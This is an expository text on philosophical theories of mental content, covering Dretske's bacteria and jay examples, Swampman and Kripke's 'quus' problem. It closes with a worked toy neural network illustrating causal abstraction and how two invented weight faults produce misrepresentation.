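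Kopp (2008) explains in *The identification and interpretation of fossil magnetotactic bacteria* that many magnetic bacteria grow best in a narrow band between water with oxygen and water without it. A cell may need to swim up or down to reach this band. Frankel had already described bacteria that can swim both ways along a field line and use their sensitivity to oxygen to choose the direction. The magnets let such a cell search back and forth along a line instead of in three dimensions. Their function would then be to indicate the line, so neither "north" nor "less oxygen this way" would be the right content. Nobody has shown that the barbells work like this. Dretske's example holds if one stipulates that the bacteria are as he described them, but for many real bacteria the correct content may be neither north nor oxygen.

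### The worry that content is idle

Even if biologists settled what the magnetosomes represent, it would be unclear why that should matter to what the bacterium does. The force that turns the cell depends on the strength of its magnet and of the field. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the Southern Hemisphere, its alignment now indicates more oxygen ahead instead of less, but the cell keeps swimming north.

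The same worry applies to brains. One neuron makes another fire because of the electrical and chemical conditions there and then. On most of the theories discussed so far, what the firing represents also depends on the animal's surroundings, or on what happened to it or its ancestors long ago. These facts don't seem to be where they could cause the neuron to do anything. Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume. In a passage from 1990 that *It Is What You Think* quotes, he worries that content may matter as little to what a mental state does as a brick's coming from Hoboken matters to what the brick does.

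The worry is that although mental states have content, as the soprano's words do, and cause behaviour, they do not cause it *because* of their content. If so, when we say that someone took an umbrella because they believed it would rain, we identify the right inner state by a feature that had no influence on what they did.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's answer begins with a definition of behaviour, which Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but the movement is not something she did. For Dretske, behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, and the movement is only the visible end of it.

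A piece of behaviour therefore has two kinds of cause. The triggering cause is what set off the process this time, and the structuring cause is why C leads to M and not to some other movement. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This fully explains what triggered the opening, but not why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. Dretske, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), makes the same distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes.

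A property that plays no part in triggering a behaviour can still help explain why a system is structured to produce it. Dretske's example is the value of a coin. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, so a worthless disc of the same size and weight would work just as well. But people build machines that respond to that size and weight because coins have value.

Coins and thermostats depend on people who already have beliefs and purposes, so they can't show where content comes from. Dretske needed a case in which nobody sets up the connection between a state and its effect, and he found it in learning. A rat in a cage has an inner state that indicates that a light is on. At first this state has no effect on whether the rat presses a lever. Then the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing. After enough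 rewards, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicated the light. A state that had occurred at random would not have come to do so. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating the light, and he counts it as a belief or at least a simple forerunner of one.

Lockery and Stich checked this sketch against what neuroscientists knew in 1989. Researchers had long ago found brain states that vary with particular stimuli, and they could produce simple movements by stimulating parts of the brain and spinal cord. They knew little about how rewards link such brain states to movements, but much more about classical conditioning, in which one stimulus regularly accompanies another, as the bell accompanied the meat powder for Pavlov's dogs. Lockery and Stich thought Dretske's account fitted the known mechanisms well.

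### The jay and the bacterium

Another of Dretske's examples is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly. Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweed, and many of the adults contain enough of its poison to make a bird vomit. Blue jays that have suffered this refuse monarchs afterwards, so let the bird be a jay. The next day it sees a viceroy, a different butterfly with much the same orange and black wings, and leaves it alone, although in the example the viceroy would have made a good meal. (Biologists have since found that many viceroys taste nasty too, but any harmless look-alike would do.)

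The sight of the viceroy triggers the refusal by putting the jay's brain into a state, C, which makes the jay turn away. A physiologist could trace this sequence without mentioning monarchs, since none are nearby. But the day before, C made the jay peck. C now makes the jay turn away because the jay was sick after eating a monarch, and because C had indicated that a monarch was there. If C had occurred whenever a cloud passed, the sickness would not have given C control over what the jay eats. What C indicated is therefore a structuring cause of the refusal. When the viceroy triggers C, C misrepresents it as a monarch, and the jay misses a meal because of what C represents.

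C could represent monarchs, poisonous food or orange and black wings, and which it represents is as debatable as it was for the toad. Dretske's 1986 answer would help to settle the question if the jay also learned to recognise monarchs in other ways, such as by a first taste.

The bacterium also has an inner state that indicates something and steers it. The state has steered this particular bacterium since the cell divided from its parent, because a magnet turns in a field. It didn't come to steer the cell because of what it indicated. Selection favoured cells whose magnets led them to the mud, but selection works by letting some cells multiply while others die. The population in the coil reversed without any individual cell having to change its polarity.

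Sober imagines a school that admits children to a certain room only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, who is one of them, can. To explain that, we would have to ask about Sam's lessons. Similarly, selection explains why most of the magnetic bacteria in some New England mud seek north, but any one of them seeks north because it inherited part of its parent's chain. Neander disputes the general point, because selection that builds up over many generations also affects which variations can arise next.

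If Dretske is right, most of what a toad does fails the test too, because toads inherit most of their wiring. If a toad has learned to take food from a hand, the learned part of that behaviour would pass. Dretske accepts this kind of result. Evolution can give a state the job of indicating something, but he thinks the content of an individual's state explains its behaviour only when that individual has learned.

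### Whether the past explains the present act

A critic can accept Dretske's account of how the jay learned and still object that he has answered a different question. The monarch is gone and the jay has recovered. When the viceroy appears, the jay turns away because of the present state of its brain, and it would do so however its brain had got into that state.

Dretske would answer that the critic is explaining the movement. The jay's behaviour, on his account, is C's causing the movement, so whatever explains why C causes it explains the behaviour. This is reasonable for the jay's avoidance of orange butterflies, because the best explanation is surely that one made it sick. It is less convincing when we explain people's actions by beliefs they have only just formed. Lockery and Stich retell Dretske's example of Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks he can get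 one there. Suppose a guest told him a minute ago that there was beer in the fridge. No past reward has linked *that* belief to walking into the kitchen, yet it causes him to go there. A defender might say that Fred learned about fridges, kitchens and what guests say on separate occasions, and that his action draws on all of these. But then the account has to explain how separately learned states combine to produce a new action, and the examples of the rat and the jay don't show how. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's notion of representation is useful for animal psychology but is a poor model of human thought.

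Critics have also asked whether the structuring cause is really a fact about content. C gained its new effect because it had indicated monarchs. But according to Dretske, C represents monarchs only once it has the function of indicating them, and it acquires this function by gaining control over the jay's movements. The content then seems to appear too late to explain how C gained that control. Dretske's view is that C acquires its meaning at the moment when what it indicates starts to explain what it does. The viceroy is still a problem for this reply. When the jay sees a viceroy, C does not indicate a monarch, because there isn't one, so a false belief can owe its influence only to occasions when the same state was accurate. That may be true of habits like the jay's, but it gives content a smaller role than most people have in mind when they say that a false belief made someone miss a train.

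### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by chance, turning other material there into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing his philosophy papers. Only the lightning explains why Swampman's brain is organised as it is. If content requires selection or learning, he has no beliefs, desires or memories, although he behaves exactly as Davidson would have.

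Most people find this hard to accept, and critics have used it to argue that theories like Dretske's are wrong about what content is. Swampman also strengthens the worry that content plays no part in explaining behaviour. A swamp jay, an exact copy of the trained one, would have C, and C would make it turn away from viceroys. If the copy does this without content, it is hard to see what content adds to the explanation of the original's behaviour.

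Some philosophers, including Millikan and Neander, have denied that Swampman has mental states. Others, such as David Papineau, think it doesn't matter what we would say about him, because a theory of content is about real creatures. Similarly, chemists don't have to worry that we can imagine a liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst but isn't H₂O. Papineau concedes that *actual* Swampmen would threaten the theory if they were common, though we could dismiss a few as oddities.

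There may be many such cases. One is the first animal whose brain had a state that responded to snakes and made it keep its distance. A chance mutation produced the state, which helped the animal survive, and its young inherited it. Parent and young avoid snakes in the same way. But the young have the state partly because of what it did for the parent, so in them it has a selected function and, on these theories, a content, while in the parent it has neither. This is true even if evolution is gradual, because some animal was the first to take the final step, however small. Every inherited kind of representation must have begun in an animal like this.

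The bacteria in Frankel's coil are close to a living example. In the first week, a daughter cell that happened to build a south-seeking chain swam down to the mud, just as its descendants did a month later. Past success explains the descendants' polarity but not the first cell's. The example is imperfect because selection had already favoured having a chain, whatever its polarity.

The argument is more damaging to theories that identify conscious experience with a kind of representational content, as Dretske's and Michael Tye's do. On such a theory, the first animal with a state of pain would have felt nothing, while its offspring would have felt pain, even though both pulled away from danger in the same way. Tye once suggested that an animal without the right history can still represent whatever its states track while it is thriving in its surroundings. That would give the first snake-avoider's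 state its content, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose an animal wastes energy fleeing a harmless creature, and a disease then makes that creature deadly. The animal flees as before, but fleeing now helps it thrive, so the other creature's disease would give the animal's state a content and perhaps make it conscious.

Dretske has a better reply to the charge that content is idle than to the charge that he has misdescribed Swampman. Two things can behave alike for different reasons. If one person connects a garage door to a thermostat as a joke and another does it to cool the house, the doors open in the same way, but the wish for a cool house still explains why the second one opens. Similarly, a freak of lightning explains why the swamp jay turns away from viceroys, but the trained jay still does so because its inner state once indicated something that made it sick.

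### Changing the content while holding the vehicle fixed

Other philosophers defend content by appealing to a general theory of causation. On James Woodward's interventionist theory, one factor is causally relevant to another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Content seems to pass this test easily. If an experimenter dyes the viceroy's wings so that the jay takes it for a white butterfly it likes, the jay eats it. If the guest tells Fred that the beer is in the garage, he goes to the garage. Applying the test doesn't require knowing how content affects neurons, only whether behaviour would change.

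But these interventions also change the vehicle. Dyeing the wings puts the jay's brain into a different state, and that state may explain the jay's behaviour regardless of what it represents. A researcher would normally separate the effects of two factors by changing one and holding the other fixed. Here that means changing what C represents while leaving C and its connections exactly as they are.

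Interventionists often reply that the demand makes no sense. Nobody can heat a pan of water while every molecule keeps moving exactly as before, yet heating water can boil it. This is a good answer if the vehicle and its present organisation determine the content, as the motion of the molecules determines the temperature. On Dretske's theory they don't. The swamp jay has the same C, but without content. A jay from a region with poisonous viceroys and no monarchs could learn from a viceroy to avoid such butterflies and end up in the same physical condition, but its C would represent viceroys. All three jays turn away from the same butterflies. So we can change or remove the content while holding the vehicle fixed, and behaviour stays the same.

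The bacteria also show that behaviour depends on the vehicle. A magnetic field of several hundred gauss can swap the poles of a cell's chain of magnets, and the cell then swims in the opposite direction. Its ancestral history hasn't changed, so on a historical theory the function of its magnets hasn't changed either.

However, holding the vehicle fixed is not always a fair test. Once gunpowder has caught fire, it makes no difference to the explosion whether anyone lit the fuse, but lighting the fuse may still have caused it. The jay's sickness affects its later behaviour by changing the connections in its brain, so holding those connections fixed will hide the influence of what C indicated. To detect that influence, an experimenter would have to intervene before the jay learned, for example by feeding it only monarchs raised on a harmless plant. Its C would then have indicated nothing that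 made it sick, and the jay would eat the viceroy.

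## Addition or "quus": whether dispositions fix what a person means

Dretske's jay learned to avoid monarchs by eating one. Children learn to add from many more examples, but still a limited number, and can then do sums that nobody has done before. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes one way of continuing from those examples right and another wrong. Kripke found the problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and set it out without endorsing it. It is a problem for any theory that tries to explain what a state represents by the responses of the person or animal that has it.

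### 68 + 57

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some such limit, and Kripke chose a low one for convenience.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. According to the sceptic, what she meant by "plus" all along was "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

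x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10. They agree on every sum Jones has ever done, so her past answers fit both equally well.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but questions whether what Jones meant by "plus" required her to add. She may appeal to any fact about her past behaviour, her mind or her brain, and the sceptic will grant that she remembers it perfectly. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that this makes the challenge different from ordinary doubts about what people can know. If someone who had all the facts still couldn't say which rule Jones was following, there would be no fact about which it was. Kripke thought the quus hypothesis was obviously false, but if it is, something must make it so.

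Jones might say that she learned a general method. To add 68 and 57, she counts out a heap of each size, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has never counted a heap formed from heaps that large, and the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 in such cases. Mental pictures don't help either, since two people could have the same picture of two heaps and give different answers.

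David Lewis accepted the obvious reply, that someone who adds large numbers is doing the same as before and someone who "quadds" them is not. He held that this sameness is objective, because some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are easier to mean. On his view, quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports doubts about whether a notion of naturalness that suits physical properties also applies to arithmetical functions. It is also unclear how Jones knows what she means, since she answers 125 without first considering which function is more natural.

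Saying that Jones had addition in mind would not answer the sceptic, because a thought about addition also has a correctness condition, and the sceptic can ask what gives it that condition. Boghossian concludes that if the argument applies to words, it also applies to thoughts.

### What Jones would have said

A more promising answer is that Jones was ready to say 125 before anyone asked. In a passage Jackman quotes, Kripke says that on this view, to have meant plus is to have been such that one would have answered 125 if asked for 68 + 57. Philosophers call this readiness a disposition. A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Dispositions cover cases that have not come up, so they rule out the version of quus that switches to 5 at 57.

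Causal theories of content have the same form as dispositional theories of meaning. On the simplest causal theory, a person's mental symbol "horse" stands for whatever they are disposed to apply it to. Boghossian therefore thinks Kripke's objections to dispositional theories also apply to causal ones.

One objection is that Jones's dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions then fit both functions, just as her past answers did.

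Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass on a kitchen shelf is disposed to break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would crumble long before anyone got it there. Perhaps Jones is similarly disposed to give the sum of numbers she'll never reach. Kripke had objected that nobody can tell what she would say if her brain were stuffed with extra matter. Boghossian, following Fodor, thinks this standard is too strict. We know that if gases were ideal, their volume would vary inversely with pressure, even though nobody knows everything else that would be true.

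But some idealisations are plainly illegitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and faster. In 1989 Boghossian thought it was up to Kripke to show that the idealisation of Jones was of this sort. By 2015 he had a reason of his own for thinking it was, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

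One could accept this result. Perhaps nothing settles what Jones means for numbers she could never think about, but that doesn't affect her everyday arithmetic. Mistakes are a more serious problem, because people make them in everyday sums.

Smith regularly forgets to carry when she adds. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, then adds the two remaining 1s and gets 28. She gets 23 + 14 right because there is nothing to carry, but for 68 + 57 she gives 115. We would normally say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. But if she means whatever function her dispositions match, she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function for 19 and 19. Her teacher, who marks the answer wrong, has then misunderstood what she was calculating, and the two of them don't disagree. Joan's mistake about the fox became a correct use of "cat or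 small fox" in the same way.

Smith also has other dispositions. If she counts out 19 marbles and then 19 more, she gets 38, and she may look back at her working with dismay. Jackman argues that Kripke's objections only work against theories that base the meaning of a word on a single disposition to use it. A theory based on all of a person's dispositions together could survive them. Looking at all of them is surely closer to how a teacher would find out what Smith means. Such a theory still needs a way to decide which dispositions count when they conflict. Smith's willingness to accept correction is evidence that she means addition if the person correcting her can add, but someone confident who adds badly might persuade her to give up 38. If we count only the good corrections, we have assumed that she was trying to add.

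### Agreement with other people

Smith's answers differ from everybody else's, so one might define the correct answer as the one her community would give. Boghossian objects that communities make mistakes too. If he would mistake a particular cow for a horse on a dark night, so would 17,000 people like him. If agreement determined which answer is correct, they would all be right to call the cow a horse, and 28 would be the right answer in a village where everybody forgot to carry.

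The solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein also involves a community, but in a different way. On this view, no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, but people are entitled to say that she does if, roughly, her answers agree with theirs often enough. Kripke argued that without other people there would be no basis for calling anyone's answer a mistake, so a person considered entirely alone could not mean anything. Boghossian replies that we could just as well adopt a rule that mentions nobody else, such as one that lets us say Jones means addition if she has given the sum in most cases so far.

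Boghossian also suspects that it is incoherent to deny that there are facts about meaning. Suppose that "Jones means addition" doesn't state a fact and has some other use, such as telling shoppers which grocers they can trust to count apples. Something must still determine that the sentence has this use rather than a quus-like one that changes next Tuesday, and that would be a fact about meaning.

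### What people would say at their best

A natural repair is to ignore what Smith says when she is tired or rushed. With more time, a better memory and her full attention, she would presumably have said 38. On this view, what people mean depends on what they are disposed to say in ideal conditions.

Boghossian sets two requirements for such a theory. The conditions must rule out error, or the theory will once again build mistakes into the meaning. The theory must also specify them without mentioning what anyone means or believes, since that is what it sets out to explain. For any concept R, it needs conditions O such that

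if O holds, then (if S judges that x is R, then x is R)

where S is the person judging. Boghossian argues that no conditions can meet both requirements, because what people judge depends on what else they believe.

His example is Neil, who sees a currawong, an Australian bird that someone could mistake for a magpie. Neil will judge that it is a magpie if he thinks magpies look like that, if he thinks magpies are the only birds around, or if he trusts the Pope on every subject and believes the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could lead him to the same mistake, and good light and clear thinking will not remove them. The ideal conditions must exclude them all, so the theory must pick out beliefs with those contents in purely physical terms. But a theory that could do that would already have explained content and would not need ideal conditions.

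The same goes for arithmetic. Suppose Smith leaves out the 1 because she believes carrying is only for sums of money. Extra time and attention would just make her answer 28 more reliably. To get 38, we would have to assume that she has no false beliefs about how to add, and that assumption mentions the content of her beliefs.

Jared Warren has proposed a more modest version. Jones means addition if, in normal situations, the proportion of her answers that are not the sum tends towards zero as she does more problems. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering drugs, is interfering with her thinking. This deals well with careless slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sober person could meet the condition while meaning some quus-like function and getting it wrong. Warren could answer that this begs the question, since on his view to meet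 the condition is to mean addition. Smith is a harder case for him because she is sober and her mistakes don't die away with practice, so he would need some further reason to say that she means addition.

Boghossian also directs his argument at theories that appeal to evolution. If ideal conditions are those in which people's minds work as they evolved to, Neil's mind could be working that way and he could still judge that the currawong was a magpie. But this objection assumes that evolution fixes content by specifying conditions in which judgements are never false. Boghossian leaves open whether Millikan's theory does so, and it seems not to, since her account of the toad allows its prey detector to be wrong most of the time. She still has a problem with finitude, because ancestors and teachers have dealt with only finitely many cases. She could reply that the simplest explanation of past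 successes mentions sums and not "quums", but she would then have to justify the appeal to simplicity.

Boghossian concludes that people do mean things by their words, but that nobody can explain this in more basic terms. Kripke had called this kind of view "desperate", but Boghossian replies that Kripke never showed what was wrong with it.

### Correct answers and obligations

Kripke also objected that even if Jones's dispositions matched addition perfectly, they would show only what she *will* say, whereas what she means determines what she *should* say. He wrote that the relation between meaning and use is "normative, not descriptive".

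If Jones means addition, then 125 is the correct answer and 5 is incorrect, whatever she says. This is uncontroversial, and Boghossian introduces the "normativity" of meaning as just a new name for this familiar fact. But many philosophers have understood Kripke to claim something stronger, that content by itself determines what people ought to say or think. Kripke originally said that Jones should answer 125 *if* she intends to keep to what she meant before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he told a seminar in 2021 that he had meant only a conditional "should".

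Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, argues for the stronger claim that principles of correctness and rationality define every concept and every kind of attitude. To have a concept at all, a person must be disposed to follow some basic rational requirements, such as accepting certain simple inferences. On this view, when people reason badly, as they often do, tiredness or something else has kept the disposition from showing, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The view has some appeal. It is hard to see what would make a state a belief about addition if no answer to a sum could count for or against it, and telling Smith that her answer is wrong sounds like a criticism.

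The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that norms of this kind could not guide anyone. To follow a rule deliberately, a person has to intend to follow it and believe that it applies. That intention and belief have contents too. If those contents depended on further rules, the person would have to follow those rules first, which would take further intentions and beliefs, and so on without end.

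Anandi Hattiangadi's objection relies on the principle that people are only obliged to do what they can do. If meaning addition obliged Jones to give the sum of any two numbers, Jones would have endless obligations that nobody could meet. One could reduce the demand to a ban on wrong answers, which Jones can obey by keeping quiet. But that ban looks like a rule about belief and assertion, not about content, because someone can imagine that 68 + 57 is 5, or suppose it for the sake of argument, without doing anything wrong.

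*Norms of Intentionality* replies to both objections by comparing beliefs and desires to a map. A piece of paper is a map of Eugene, Oregon, because its purpose is to match Eugene, and it ought to match in the sense that it is a defective map if it doesn't. This standard applies without the map having to interpret or follow a rule, so there is no regress. The map's inability to act doesn't matter either, because calling it defective doesn't blame it. On this view, beliefs ought to match the world in the same sense, and desires ought to have the world match them.

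In one of the paper's examples, Joe draws a map of Eugene from memory and gets some streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing Eugene. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical down to the last molecule, and the streets Joe got wrong are exactly the ones José wants to move. Only Joe's sheet is mistaken about those streets. The difference lies in what each sheet is for, so examining the sheets could not reveal it. Purposes can come from a designer or user, as here, or from a selected function, as with the toad's prey detector.

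This answers the regress but gives up much of what made the stronger claim interesting. An inaccurate map falls short of a standard even if no one has failed in a duty. David Papineau thinks that selected functions determine content, but he denies that they are norms in the sense of telling people what to do. In his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a pair of papers by him and Julia Tanney, he remarks that evolution may have designed his knuckles for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone.

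For Papineau, truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. People who want a fast car ought to tune the engine, and people who want true beliefs ought to look at the evidence and check their sums. There can also be moral reasons to want the truth, for example about the dangers of smoking. All the "oughts" that apply to belief come from wanting or valuing truth, not from content itself. Smith ought to carry the 1 because she wants the right change, or because other people are relying on her figures.

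Papineau tests this on an elderly man who can do nothing to change his odds of getting cancer, and who avoids any evidence about them because he knows the real odds would upset him. Papineau sees nothing wrong with this. If content itself obliged people to follow the evidence, the man would be violating a duty, even if it was a minor one that his peace of mind outweighed. Defenders of such duties can insist that he is, and Papineau admits that the example won't convert them. He adds that infants and animals seem to have beliefs without being sensitive to any norms of reasoning. That is harder for his opponents to accommodate, unless they adopt the map-maker's sense of "ought", in which a belief can fall short of a standard that the believer has never heard of.

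### The gap that remains

Papineau thinks that the puzzles about rule-following arise only for philosophers who explain content by means of norms, but they seem to arise for other philosophers too. Even if nobody were obliged to answer correctly, 5 would still be the wrong answer for someone who meant addition and the right one for someone who meant quus. The elderly man does nothing wrong by ignoring the odds of cancer, but his cheerful belief about them is still true or false. With or without norms, a theory of content has to explain what makes one of these correctness conditions the right one to ascribe.

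The part of Kripke's argument that survives is therefore narrower than his sceptic's conclusion that nobody means anything, but harder to avoid. A list of the answers someone gives, or would give, doesn't by itself determine which are mistakes. Smith's answers are equally consistent with adding badly and with performing some other operation flawlessly. To prefer the first description, we need further facts about causes and effects, such as what she was taught, what she uses her answers for, or how she reacts when the till doesn't balance. We also have to explain why each of these facts counts towards the standard instead of being one more thing that Smith might get wrong.

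## A small neural network that nearly compares two pairs correctly

An observer who could watch and change every step inside Smith's head might be able to tell whether she was adding badly. Nobody can do this with a person, but researchers routinely do it with artificial neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. Changing a single number in it is enough to produce errors. Depending on the number, the fault lies either in what an inner state responds to or in what that state causes.

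### The network and its task

The network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, in two pairs. It should output "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) should give "yes", because the numbers differ within each pair. Psychologists use tasks of this form, with pictures instead of numbers, to test for abstract thought, since the answer depends on a relation between two relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do these tasks, but pigeons have not succeeded.

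A neural network consists of units that each hold a number. To get the value of a unit, one multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by fixed weights and adds up the results. In this network, a negative total then becomes 0. If the inputs are x1 to x4, the first layer of inner units holds

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

When the second pair match, h3 and h4 are both 0. When they differ, one of the two units is 1. The sum h3 + h4, which we can call q, is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a difference. The sum h1 + h2, or p, does the same for the first pair. The next layer holds p, q and the amount by which either exceeds the other, and the output is

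y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no".

For the inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair match, so p is 0. The second pair differ, so h4 is 1 and q is 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". For (1, 0, 0, 1), both p and q are 1, so the total is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98. This becomes 0, which means "yes". The network gives the correct answer for these and the other 14 possible inputs.

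One text version of the paper prints the last two output weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. This must be an error, because the network would then output 1.98, or "no", for (1, 0, 0, 1), and would fail whenever both pairs differ. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which this one simplifies, also subtracts these terms.

### What stands for "the second pair match"

A programmer would describe the task more simply. Let B1 be 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, let B2 record the same about the second pair, and output "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal. The theory of causal abstraction says when such a description is true of a more complicated system. Matching the system's outputs is not enough. Each variable in the simple description must also correspond to something in the system, so that changing either has the same results. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues,

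τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed system, H is the simple description and i is an intervention on L. The function ω translates that intervention into one on H, and τ translates the resulting state of L into a state of H. Applying i to L and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same state of H as applying the translated intervention ω(i) to H.

In the small network, B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 together. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 1), so the output is "no". If we set h3 and h4 to 0, the values they have when the second pair matches, then p and q are both 0 and the output changes to "yes". The simple description predicts this, because setting B2 to 1 makes it equal to B1. If the inputs are (1, 0, 0, 1), the same intervention changes the output from "yes" to "no", as the description also predicts.

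So the state that stands for "the second pair match" has no fixed effect on the output. The effect it should have depends on what the network has registered about the first pair, much as what someone should do when they believe it will rain depends on what else they believe and want.

Researchers usually test such a correspondence by running the network on one input, copying in the values that some of its units have on another input, and checking whether the output matches the one the simple description predicts. The proportion of matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. With 16 inputs, there are 256 ways to copy h3 and h4 from one run to another, and the small network gives the predicted output in all of them.

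These tests only use values that some input produces. No input makes h3 and h4 both 1, because x3 can't be both greater and less than x4. Geiger and colleagues translate "h3 equals h4" as "the second pair match", so this state would count as a match if their rule covered it. But q would be 2, and the rest of the network would treat the pair as different. The theory avoids this conflict by leaving such states untranslated.

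### Harding's three criteria

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models, and it does not by itself establish that a unit represents anything. Geiger and colleagues connect causal abstraction to representation using three criteria from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). By these criteria, part of a network represents a property if its activity carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could misrepresent the property.

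Harding tests for information with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's inner activity, such as whether a statement given to a language model is true. There is no need to train a probe for the small network. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, h3 and h4 carry one bit of information about whether the numbers in the second pair match, which is the maximum possible. They also carry information about which number in the pair is larger, because a different unit is active in each case.

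An intervention can test whether the network uses information about a property by reducing that information while disturbing everything else as little as possible. If the network then does worse, it was using the information. Holding h3 and h4 at 0 removes everything they carry about the second pair, and the network gets only 8 of the 16 answers right. Swapping the values of h3 and h4 reverses what they indicate about which number is larger, but the output never changes because it depends only on their sum. The units therefore carry information about both properties, but the network uses only one.

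In a large network, nobody knows in advance how later layers read the activity of earlier ones, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers. He requires an intervention to work on every probe that could plausibly resemble those layers.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by asking whether correcting the activity would improve the output. Suppose the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the activity to indicate a noun, while leaving other information alone, should then make BERT more likely to judge the sentence grammatical. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from having no representation, where the activity carries no information about parts of speech on any input.

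No input makes h3 and h4 misrepresent the second pair, but an experimenter can make them do so by setting them to 0 when the pair differ. Misrepresentation is therefore possible, as the third criterion requires. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop this criterion. It argues that representing or misrepresenting something explains nothing on its own, so a test for representation need not mention error. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, as Harding does, because the resulting ascriptions are less general. The intact network passes with or without the criterion, but error matters more once the network starts giving wrong answers.

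### Two faults

Neither of the following faults comes from Geiger and colleagues. Both are invented for illustration, and each changes one weight.

The input fault changes the weight from x4 to h4, the entry in the fourth row and fourth column of the first weight matrix, from 1 to 0. h4 then becomes max(0, −x3), which is 0 for every input. A second pair of (1, 0) still activates h3, but (0, 1) now leaves both h3 and h4 at 0, as a matching pair does.

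For the output fault, restore that weight and change the last output weight from −0.99 to −1.01. The units h3 and h4 work perfectly again, but the output is now

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 1.01q)

If only the second pair differ, the total is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01. This becomes 0, so the output is "yes" when it should be "no".

| First pair | Second pair | Intact network | With the input fault | With the output fault |
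|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | yes | yes |
| match | (1, 0) | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| match | (0, 1) | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| differ | match | no | no | no |
| differ | (1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| differ | (0, 1) | yes | no (wrong) | yes |

Each wrong answer in the table covers two inputs, because the first pair can match in two ways and differ in two ways. Each broken network therefore gets 4 of the 16 inputs wrong. Both wrongly output "yes" for (1, 1, 0, 1).

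Interchange intervention accuracy does not distinguish the two broken networks either. If one copies h3 and h4 between runs in all 256 ways, each network agrees with the simple description 192 times, or 75 per cent. With the input fault, all the failures come from runs in which the copied values belonged to the pair (0, 1). With the output fault, they all come from copying the values for a differing pair into a run where the first pair match. One can therefore identify the fault by checking which interventions fail.

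Harding's tests separate the two more directly. In the network with the input fault, h3 and h4 carry only about 0.31 bits about whether the second pair matches, down from 1. Given the input (1, 1, 0, 1), both are 0. Setting h3 to 1, the value it would have if the second pair were (1, 0), changes the output to the correct "no". Because changing the state in this way corrects the output, the state misrepresented the pair as matching, by Harding's test.

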